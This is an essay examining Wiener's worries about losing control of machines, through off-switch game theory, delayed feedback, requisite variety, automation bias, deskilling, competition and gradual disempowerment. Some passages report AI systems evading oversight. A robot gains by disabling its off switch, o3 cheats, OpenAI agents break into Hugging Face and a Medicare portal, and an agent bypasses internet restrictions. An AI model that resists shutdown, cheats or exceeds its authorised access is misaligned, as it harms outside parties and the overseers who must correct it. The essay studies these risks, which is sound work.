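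Waiting for her decision is worthwhile only if her veto depends on what the action is worth to her. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting yields an average of 1, half the 2 that acting yields, so the robot should act. A machine has no reason to accept random interruptions, even if they sometimes prevent a mistake.

### When the result fails

The robot may take human mistakes into account. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. For a more confident robot, the limit is lower.

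| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot gains by deferring only while it judges the person less likely to be wrong than itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled error more realistically, with people erring mostly when little is at stake, and found the same tension between the robot's uncertainty and the person's fallibility. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to a person who ever errs.

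Sometimes the robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot reasons the same way. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10, a bad one −10 and switching off 0. Suppose also that the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and that the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. Acting is really worth 2 on average and waiting 5.5, so the person loses her veto when she most needs it.

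How a machine estimates what people want therefore matters. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person signals her preferences and a robot uses machine learning to estimate her utilities from the signals. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty. The paper concludes that developers should not use learning models that ignore uncertainty. An ordinary reward model ignores it, since it gives each answer a single number with no estimate of how wrong that number might be.

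*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine may gain by disabling its off switch even when its supervisor is perfectly rational, if she can't see everything that matters. In an invented example, a machine knows whether a repair to a power plant is minor or major, and its supervisor knows whether the backup generator works. The machine can ask permission but can't explain the job. A minor repair is always worth doing, but a major one without the backup would be a disaster. If the generator is broken, a careful supervisor has to refuse every request, including the harmless ones. The machine therefore serves her better by doing minor repairs without asking. Letting it explain the job would solve this case, but a machine that knows far more than its supervisor will always leave something out.

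Another approach makes the stop command depend less on such calculations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for a machine that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks its off switch nor presses it, and that otherwise does its work. It treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. In a "non-Archimedean" ranking, no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one, so no number of finished repairs, for example, could justify ignoring a command to stop. Such a ranking would remove the incentive to trade obedience for results, though engineers would still have to get a learning machine to adopt it.

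That difficulty applies to Russell's proposal as a whole. The robot in the off-switch game has the goal of doing what the person wants, and lacks only knowledge of what that is. Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain why o3 cheated, since it could state that the user would not have wanted this. The theorem describes what a machine with the robot's goal would do with its off switch, but current training methods reward a model for its score, and nobody has shown that they produce such a machine.

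## Can people correct a machine in time?

Wiener's second premise was that people may be unable to notice and stop a machine that departs from its makers' purpose before it does lasting harm. His reasons were mainly about timing. In his 1960 article, he wanted people's understanding of a machine to keep pace with its performance, since otherwise their criticism would come too late to prevent a disaster.

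### Two time scales

Wiener's simplest example is a driver who cannot react before the car hits a wall. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers about 28 metres a second. If the driver needs a second and a half to see the wall and press the brake, the car travels about 42 metres before it starts to slow down, so it will hit a wall 40 metres away however good its brakes are. At 30 kilometres an hour the car travels only about 13 metres in that time, and the same driver can easily stop before the wall.

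A correction comes in time only if people can notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible. Any of these steps can take too long. The sorcerer's apprentice notices the flood at once, but Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The owner of the bottle factory, by contrast, could stop production whenever he liked, but he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

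The bottle factory can overproduce badly even if it is slow. If it makes 1,000 bottles a day, customers buy 600, and the owner sees the sales figures twice a year, he will have about 72,000 unsold bottles before he suspects anything. With weekly figures he would have 2,800, even though the machinery runs at the same speed.

Wiener's ataxic patient has this problem because he cannot feel where his legs are. Wiener thought that losing this sense could disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis. In *God and Golem*, he describes artificial hands with motors that move the fingers in response to electrical signals from the forearm muscles. The wearer cannot feel anything through such a hand. As a partial remedy, Wiener suggests putting pressure gauges in the fingertips and connecting them to vibrators on the skin of the stump, so that the wearer learns to read the vibrations as touch. By the same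 reasoning, an owner who wants to keep control of a factory should spend money on instruments as well as switches.

Wiener thought that two controllers with very different time scales work badly together, whichever is slower. He saw the development of science as a process in which 50 years are like a day in a person's life, so a single scientist sees too little of it to judge whether it serves the ends he cares about. People can therefore fail to correct a slow process as well as a fast one. An official who holds her post for three years, for example, will hardly notice a change that takes thirty.

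### How delay spoils a sound correction

Late information can do worse than postpone a correction, because a correction that would have worked on time may make matters worse when it comes late. Suppose that the keeper of a reservoir has to hold the water at a certain level, and that a storm leaves it 10 centimetres too high. Each day she reads a report of the level and lets out 80 per cent of the excess it shows. If the report shows a shortfall, she holds back 80 per cent of that. Otherwise the inflow and outflow balance. If *x*(*t*) is the error on day *t*, *k* the fraction she corrects and *d* the age of her report in days, then

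*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*).

When *d* is 0, this rule is the same as the one for the hand that reaches for a pencil. The table gives the error in centimetres when *k* is 0.8. A minus sign means the water is too low.

| Day | Report from today (*d* = 0) | Report from yesterday (*d* = 1) | Report two days old (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
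| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −32.0 |

The keeper follows the same sensible rule in all three columns. With today's report, she almost solves the problem in two days. With yesterday's, she overshoots several times, but the swings die away. With a report two days old, she keeps letting water out after the level is right, then keeps holding it back after the level has recovered, and each swing is larger than the one before.

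The error dies out only if *k* is below a limit that depends on the delay:

limit on *k* = 2 cos(π*d* / (2*d* + 1)).

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one day, about 0.62 with two days, and about 0.15 with ten. Her 0.8 is below the first two limits and above the last two. People who hear bad news late are often tempted to respond forcefully, but in a loop like this one, doing so makes the swings grow.

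The keeper could respond more gently, correcting only 30 per cent of the error shown in a report two days old. The level then settles after one modest overshoot, but it is still 7 centimetres too high on day 3 and has barely settled by day 12. That may be fine for a reservoir, but it would not help the driver in front of the wall, whose correction comes late and must be strong.

A better solution is to remember what she has already done. On day 3, her report still shows the level from day 1, which was 10 centimetres too high. But she let out 8 centimetres on day 2, so she can work out that the real excess is now 2, and she lets out 1.6. The swings disappear, and although the correction starts late, the error then shrinks as fast as it would with no delay. She can do this because she knows how the reservoir responds to the gate. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant argued that any good regulator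 must contain a model of what it regulates.

Understanding a machine can therefore make up for late reports of what it does. Wiener worried that people lose this understanding as they automate. He wrote that when people program a machine to work out its own tactics, its designer and operator lose an effective grasp of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. An operator who cannot predict what the machine will do next has to wait for the report, with nothing to offset the delay.

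### Too many faults and too few responses

A supervisor with perfect and immediate information can still fail if she has too few ways to respond. Ashby described this as a game, which *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reprints from his textbook. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other, R (for regulator), sees that choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R tries to get the same good outcome every time.

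For example, a disturbance can leave a pointer at any of 12 positions on a dial, numbered from 0 to 11, and an operator wants it at 0. She has three buttons. One leaves the pointer where it is, one turns it back 4 places and one turns it back 8. If the pointer is at 9, she can bring it to 1, and if it is at 6, she can bring it to 2. She can always bring it to 0, 1, 2 or 3, but she cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. She would need 12 buttons to bring it to 0 every time.

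She has to deal with 12 positions using three buttons, so she must use at least one button for four or more positions. Each button sends different positions to different places, so those positions lead to at least four different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, here 12 ÷ 3 = 4. *Ashby Ch 11* also gives the law in logarithms, where the variety left in the outcome is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the regulator. In bits, that is about 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes.

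The law depends on Ashby's condition that no outcome appears twice in the same column. An off switch breaks this condition in a useful way. Whatever fault a printing press develops, switching it off produces the same outcome, a stopped press, so one response is enough for every fault. People who say they can always pull the plug are relying on this, and for a printing press they are right. But the stopped machine must also be an acceptable outcome. A pilot who switches off all the engines in flight, or an engineer who shuts down the electricity grid in January, also produces a single outcome, but one that nobody wants. As people come to depend on a machine, its off switch becomes less useful, even if it still works.

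Buffering is one easier way to reduce the number of responses that people need, because it absorbs disturbances without anyone having to choose a response. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for it. A house with thick walls needs less heating, and a hospital with a week's stock of medicine has time to find out why a delivery program has failed.

Ashby also thought that people could amplify their capacity to regulate, much as a crane amplifies the strength of its driver. Under his law, regulation can't come from nothing, but a small regulator can use its capacity to build a larger one. For example, a caretaker who looks after 100 rooms and can visit 20 a day could adjust each room's radiators by hand only once every five days. If he installed a thermostat on each visit instead, after five days every room's temperature would be regulated all the time.

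By choosing the thermostats, the caretaker has settled many thousands of small adjustments, which suggests that slow people can sometimes govern fast machines. But this works because he can trust the thermostats to keep to the temperature he sets. If people use one learning machine to supervise another, they have to ask the same questions about the supervisor as they did about the first machine. Two supervisors that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent. But if engineers trained both in the same way, the two may miss the same faults, and the second would then add almost nothing.

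### Losing control to nobody in particular

Most accounts of how people could lose control over AI describe a system that escapes its overseers. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that such accounts seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it. They add that control over objects is not enough, because a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

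They name four requirements and often illustrate them with a delivery company. The company must be able to set goals and change them, for instance when bad weather closes a road. It needs a working control loop and requisite variety, such as enough trucks. The goals of its parts must also agree well enough with its own, so that drivers want to deliver the parcels rather than steal them.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and count only the second as requisite variety. In 2014 the Swiss air force had aircraft but operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to rely on France and Italy. Similarly, if a supervisor has the authority to overrule a program in a hundred ways but her employer lets her use only two of them, she has two responses.

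People can fail any of these four tests even if no AI has gained anything. Chin and colleagues mention scientific journals flooded with fake submissions and courts that receive fabricated evidence. Suppose an editor can check 20 papers a week and 200 arrive. She will take ten weeks to check one week's papers, give each paper a tenth of the attention, or turn most of them away unread. The journal loses its ability to pick out good work, although no machine runs it or is trying to.

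Machines can destroy people's control without gaining it themselves, so machine rule need not be a transfer of power in which machines gain whatever people lose. Ellul had assumed something like this transfer when he argued that technique gains autonomy as people lose it.

But the definition is also very broad. It implies that a company loses some control when an earthquake stops its trucks, and that a traveller loses some when she misses a flight. Chin and colleagues accept this, holding that control comes in degrees and that one must always ask who has lost it and at what level. The traveller who rebooks for the next day has lost control of her timetable but not of her holiday. The *Titanic* would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of the passengers could still have reached New York.

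These levels matter more to the question of dominance than the definition does. People who lose control of a machine still control what they care about if they can get it another way. A machine dominates people in practice only if they depend on it and have no alternative, and most failures of control do not involve both conditions. But a society that removes its alternatives to save money can turn an ordinary breakdown into something worse, even though the machine has not changed.

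### The crash of May 2010

Financial markets were among the first places where programs acted too fast for people to intervene. Within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close.

The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published an account that September. It begins at 2.32 p.m., when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the price of leading American shares and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one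 another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one period of 14 seconds, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

The selling program's designers presumably chose volume as a sign because high volume usually means that the market can absorb more sales. But the program's own sales raised the volume, so the sign became misleading and the feedback turned positive.

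At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange in Chicago stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Officials could not have weighed the evidence in five seconds, but people had written the safeguard's rule beforehand. The episode supports Ashby's answer, since people, who regulate slowly, had built a faster regulator.

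The halt also worked without anyone knowing what had caused the crash. Five years later, in 2015, American prosecutors accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with orders that he meant to cancel, and economists still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

But the halt covered only the futures. Many shares and funds kept falling for several minutes, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before, some at a penny. After the crash of 1987, regulators had introduced safeguards that would stop trading across the whole stock market, but the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which never fell that far.

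The exchanges cancelled the worst of the trades hours later. This was still in time, because a trade is a record that people can reverse more easily than they can recall a missile. Making an action reversible gives people longer to correct it, even if they cannot slow the machine or act faster themselves.

### When nobody is watching

The crash fits Wiener's idea of a machine that acts too fast for people to correct, but slower failures may be more common. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used automatic pricing programs that, according to Chin and colleagues, drove the price of one book above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the listing and worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Together they raised the price by about 27 per cent each day. At that rate a $100 book would pass $23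 million after 52 days. Either seller could easily have stopped the increases on any of those days if he had checked the price.

Someone whose job is to watch the machine may also fail to correct it in time. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chin and colleagues note that the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. An attentive driver needs less than two seconds to react. The American accident investigators found that the operator at the wheel, who was there to take over, had been looking at her phone.

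People who only supervise a task lose track of it and take over badly when they have to. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Schrills and Franke (2026) argue in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that AI makes this old problem worse without changing its structure. Users of a heating system run by a neural network are unsure when it will switch on, as they were with earlier automatic systems, but the neural network's workings are harder to follow.

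Schrills and Franke also point out that what a controller perceives has already been selected, combined and filtered. In a modern system, software does much of this before a person sees anything. They offer their model as a framework that still needs testing, but this observation makes Wiener's comparison with ataxia more worrying. The operator may have plenty of information, all of which has passed through the machine she is supposed to check. Schrills and Franke want people to contribute information of their own. In emergency care, for example, a program may predict from health records what a patient will need, while the staff know that he speaks a language nobody on the ward understands and will need more help than the program expects.

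Speed can also cause trouble indirectly, by giving people more to check than they can manage. In a July 2026 study of 802 software developers, He and colleagues drew attention to the load on people who review code. Suppose that a reviewer takes 12 minutes over each change and so gets through 40 in an eight-hour day. If her colleagues submit 38 a day, she keeps up. If AI helps them to submit 60, the backlog grows by 20 a day, and after 30 working days 600 changes are waiting, which is 15 days' work. She then sees each new change three weeks after someone wrote it, like the reservoir keeper working from old reports. She could avoid the delay by cutting each review to 8 minutes, but she would notice less.

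Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long detection can take, even at a company with the technical means to stop its own systems. In one, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

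The second delay was much longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents entered a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the entry. The government's chance to respond therefore depended on how long OpenAI took to detect the entry, and then on how long the information took to reach people who had reason to act on it.

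Both cases resemble the bottle factory more than the car and the wall. Software agents work quickly, but the company could have stopped these on any day. For days or weeks, it did not know that it should. Two incidents cannot show how often this happens, since the public hears little about agents that people stop within the hour.

### Safeguards that act by themselves

A fail-safe device can act when people are too slow or too inattentive. Wiener thought such devices might be necessary but could not be sufficient, and he accepted them only for dangers that people had already recognised. For example, a good engineer arranges for a pump that is going to break down to empty itself, because that does less harm than bursting. But other dangers, Wiener wrote, "do not bear a label on their face". He was thinking above all of dangers that were remote but could end the human race, which only a careful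 study of society would reveal before they arrived.

Wiener slightly understated what these devices can do. A safeguard can cover unforeseen causes, provided that they all produce a symptom that someone anticipated. A fuse melts when the current is too high, whether the cause is a faulty kettle, a mouse in the wiring or something no electrician has ever seen. The halt in Chicago likewise responded to a price movement, regardless of its cause. Some electric trains brake when the driver stops pressing a handle, whether he has fainted, fallen asleep or jumped out.

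His objection still has force with that amendment. No fuse in the bottle factory would have melted, because the motors were running normally while the owner went bankrupt. The market-wide halts of 2010 were set to trigger at a fall of 10 per cent, and thousands of absurd trades took place without triggering one. A machine that pursues the wrong goal competently may show none of the symptoms of a machine that is breaking down. Whoever decides what a safeguard should measure can make the same kind of mistake as a designer who chooses the wrong score.

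Safeguards can also cause disturbances. After 2010, American regulators introduced short trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. By the SEC's count, turbulent trading on the morning of 24 August 2015 set off nearly 1,300 of these pauses in 471 shares and funds. When traders could not see prices for a fund's holdings, they were reluctant to trade the fund, which made its price even less reliable. Each pause worked as its designers intended, but they had reason to expect a few at a time rather than hundreds.

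This suggests using several kinds of protection with different weaknesses. An automatic halt acts quickly on almost no information. A person can then look at what has happened and, though slower, may notice something that no rule mentions. The halt helps her mainly by giving her time, and the five-second halt in Chicago was too short for that. A two-week pause in a laboratory's training run leaves time for an investigation.

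People can also slow a machine to the pace at which they can check its work. If a program can make 600 changes an hour to a hospital's records and two clerks can check 60, the hospital can limit the program to 60. The hospital does not have to predict what might go wrong, and a clerk can see every change before the next hour's changes arrive. However, the hospital gives up nine-tenths of the speed it bought the program for.

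## Will people keep decisions in their own hands?

The hospital that slows its program to the pace of two clerks must choose to do so again every month, while faster hospitals treat more patients. Wiener's third premise is that people hand decisions to machines and do not take them back. In his 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he blamed an unwillingness to make decisions, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice". Wanting to save effort or escape blame explains why people hand a decision over better than it explains why they would not take it back. Loss of skill and competition matter more there, because people may become unable to do the work themselves, and competitors may ruin anyone who goes back to doing it.

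People's loss of control would last if they could not take back the decisions they had handed to machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a situation as permanent human disempowerment only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it, so dependence alone does not qualify.

### How much people have handed over

Delegation has gone furthest in the companies that build AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

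Anthropic reported these figures about its own product and used its own models to rate who led the work. The share of code also doesn't measure who makes the decisions, since an architect whose computer draws most of the lines on a plan may still decide where the walls go. The 26 per cent is a closer measure, because whoever leads a piece of research usually chooses its next step, but people supervised that work.

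Most of the economy has moved more slowly. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the eight months to July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. We can learn little about control from these figures, because they count a firm that edits its letters with AI the same as one that lets AI set its prices.

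### Convenience

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

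The result about effort fits Wiener's charge of laziness, but a conscientious person with too much to do might behave the same way. Suppose a clerk who is paid by the form can accept a suggestion in two seconds but needs a minute to correct one. Each correction takes her as long as 30 acceptances, so she earns less when she makes one. According to the same safety report, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so her employer could probably reduce it by paying her differently.

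Other experiments find people fairly stubborn. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with US Army cadets at West Point. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. But the experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem because the machine fails to mention it, which is closer to what happened to the Uber operator in Tempe.

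In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI model, and could then revise their choice. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 per cent as much as the recommendations did. For example, if one recommendation put 80 per cent in shares and the other 30 per cent, the groups would have ended up about 18 points apart. The typical person who revised made about half of the recommended change, along with some changes unrelated to the advice.

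So people do not surrender their judgement the first time a machine advises them. But participants in such experiments make a few choices attentively, whereas an official may be looking at her thousandth suggestion after 999 good ones. Partial influence can also add up across many people. The pension experiment found that two leading AI models gave substantively different recommendations from identical information. If one of them advised a million savers, it could shift a great deal of money in one direction, even though each saver had kept most of the decision.

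### Who takes the blame

Wiener admitted that he could seldom prove that an official had used a machine to escape responsibility. A later case involving Air Canada comes close to such proof. The chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

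A person who overrules a machine also risks being blamed for the result. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors might, doctors whose patients had come to harm. They judged a doctor who gave the standard treatment more favourably when an AI system had recommended it than when the system had advised something else. A doctor who knows this has a selfish reason to follow the program's advice. He may still reject it when he is sure, but most medical decisions involve some doubt.

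People can also blame someone who had little control. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame, but her case suggests why a company might like to keep a person beside its machine, however little that person can do. A law that requires a human signature on every decision may provide someone to sue while the machine still makes the decisions.

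Courts and legislatures decide who is liable, so they can change this cause more easily than they can change human laziness. The tribunal in British Columbia decided who was liable in a dispute over the price of an air ticket.

### Skills that nobody practises

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, people are left to handle emergencies, which need the most skill, but they lose the routine practice that would have maintained that skill. Schrills and Franke think AI makes this loss worse.

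The best-known recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had routinely used such a program performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study compared unassisted examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced the program and the three months after.

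| | Before routine AI | After routine AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. If AI caused the fall, the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients they examined without AI.

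It is uncertain whether AI caused the decline. The study did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, or the season may have mattered. The 1,443 examinations also came from only 19 doctors, all experienced and all using the same AI system, so they reveal less about doctors in general than such a large number might suggest. The review found no other direct evidence of such a decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" in the opposite direction.

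The speed of the fall also casts doubt on the word "deskilling". Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, but they may have got used to waiting for the program to mark something. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance explained part of it, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Such a habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that experts want doctors to practise regularly without the program. Young doctors who have never worked without it are a harder case, because they have no earlier skill to recover.

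Loss of skill matters to Wiener's premise because it makes decisions harder to take back from a machine. Suppose that clerks in a tax office handle 90 cases in 100 correctly, and a new program handles 94. If the office dropped the program on the first day, it would get four more cases in 100 wrong. If after ten years the clerks could manage only 75 by themselves, dropping the program would mean 19 more errors in 100, even though the program had not improved.

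### Competition

Practice takes time, and so does keeping a person in charge. Suppose two shipping agents each decide whether a person must approve every contract their software makes. The table gives their yearly profits in millions.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| A drops approval | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

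A and B each earn more by dropping approval, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and earn 6, though both would have preferred 10. Wiener needed but did not quite make this argument in 1948, in which neither agent is lazy, cowardly or a worshipper of gadgets.

Now suppose that courts make a firm that drops human approval pay for the accidents that follow, at 5 million a year. Dropping approval then earns the firm 8 million against a careful rival and 1 million against a careless one, while keeping it earns 10 million and 4 million, so competition favours careful firms. Burck and Wiener disagreed about whether competition makes businesses more or less cautious with computers. Each could have been right, depending on how much of the damage falls on the firm that causes it, and how soon.

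The companies that build AI have given evidence for both possibilities in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it replaced that policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). A company in the first table would reason the same way, because it can be cautious only while no competitor is close behind. The change shows how Anthropic expected competition to affect it, but the company withdrew its promise before keeping it required a sacrifice, so this is weaker evidence than a broken promise would be.

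OpenAI stopped work several times in the same race. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had given up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the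 model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

In 1964 Robert Fano, an engineering professor at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that trying to stop computer technology was like trying to prevent a river from flowing to the sea. He recommended building dams to control the flow. OpenAI's pauses are an example of such control. They show that a leading company can stop for weeks at a time despite competition. But most of them followed an incident, and they were pauses in development. No hospital or power station relied on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had not released it. Stopping a system is easiest before anyone depends on it, so these pauses do not show whether people could withdraw one after ten years of use.

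### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from single firms to whole societies. They say institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function unless people take part. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence may weaken, even if no machine seeks power.

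Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending gives firms a reason to produce what workers want. If machines did the work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their income and much of their say over what the economy makes. They would also lose their part in business decisions, because a firm that kept slower human managers would fall behind its competitors.

The argument about culture starts from the fact that, until now, people have made, chosen and passed on every song, rumour and religion. A movement that persuaded its members to stop eating, or even just to stop working, did not spread for long. Once machines produce most of what people read and hear, and can run the economy by themselves, an idea could harm the people who hold it and still survive.

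States have had similar reasons to consider their citizens' interests. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and they can refuse. Governments that live on oil revenue have often been able to neglect their citizens. A government that taxed a few AI companies and used machines as clerks and soldiers could neglect nearly everyone. It might still hold elections, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

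Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three institutions would weaken together, so people could not rely on one to repair another, as voters in many countries did when they used the state to limit working hours. Companies run by AI could pay for lobbying and for the articles and videos that form voters' opinions. A state that depended on taxes from those companies would hesitate to restrain them. As people came to think of human judgement as slow and risky, firms and ministries would find it easier to remove the humans they still had. Each change would make the next more likely through positive feedback, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

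The account by Kulveit and colleagues resembles the systems without masters that Mumford and Ellul described, and Butler's fear of growing dependence on machines anticipated it. But their account is easier to investigate. Researchers can ask how many clerks a tax office could lose before it stopped collecting taxes, and whether that number has gone up.

Keeping a person on every team would not necessarily prevent the drift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems in practice, considers teams of people and AI whose work departs from what people would value on their own. If such teams are more efficient than people working alone, they will win the contracts. Important work could then move away from human values even though a person took part in all of it.

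### Who would still own everything

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), objects that the economic argument leaves out property. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition may force an owner to let machines run his business without supervision, but not to let them keep the profits. Even if machines did earn wages, a government could tax them. Davidson thinks the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few owners and officials. He guesses that such a concentration, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as a future in which engineers know how to give AI the right goals but every human loses power anyway. He calls his notes very rough.

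This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for most people. A woman with no shares and no job would be in nearly the same position whether a hundred billionaires or nobody controlled the machines she depended on.

Property may also be less secure than Davidson assumes, because an owner keeps what he owns only as long as courts and police enforce his title. If machines do the enforcing, ownership depends on them too. A title can outlast the power that once went with it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. Charles I fought a civil war over that power and was executed, so the example supports the possibility of ownership without control, but not the idea that owners would drift into it peacefully.

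Davidson also denies that handing decisions to machines is bad in itself. People are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and an AI with good goals might do better, so refusing its help could be a grave mistake. This is right, and Wiener's first premise allows for it, but somebody has to judge whether the AI's goals are good. Even when a machine has earned people's trust, they still need a way to find out if it stops deserving that trust as circumstances change.

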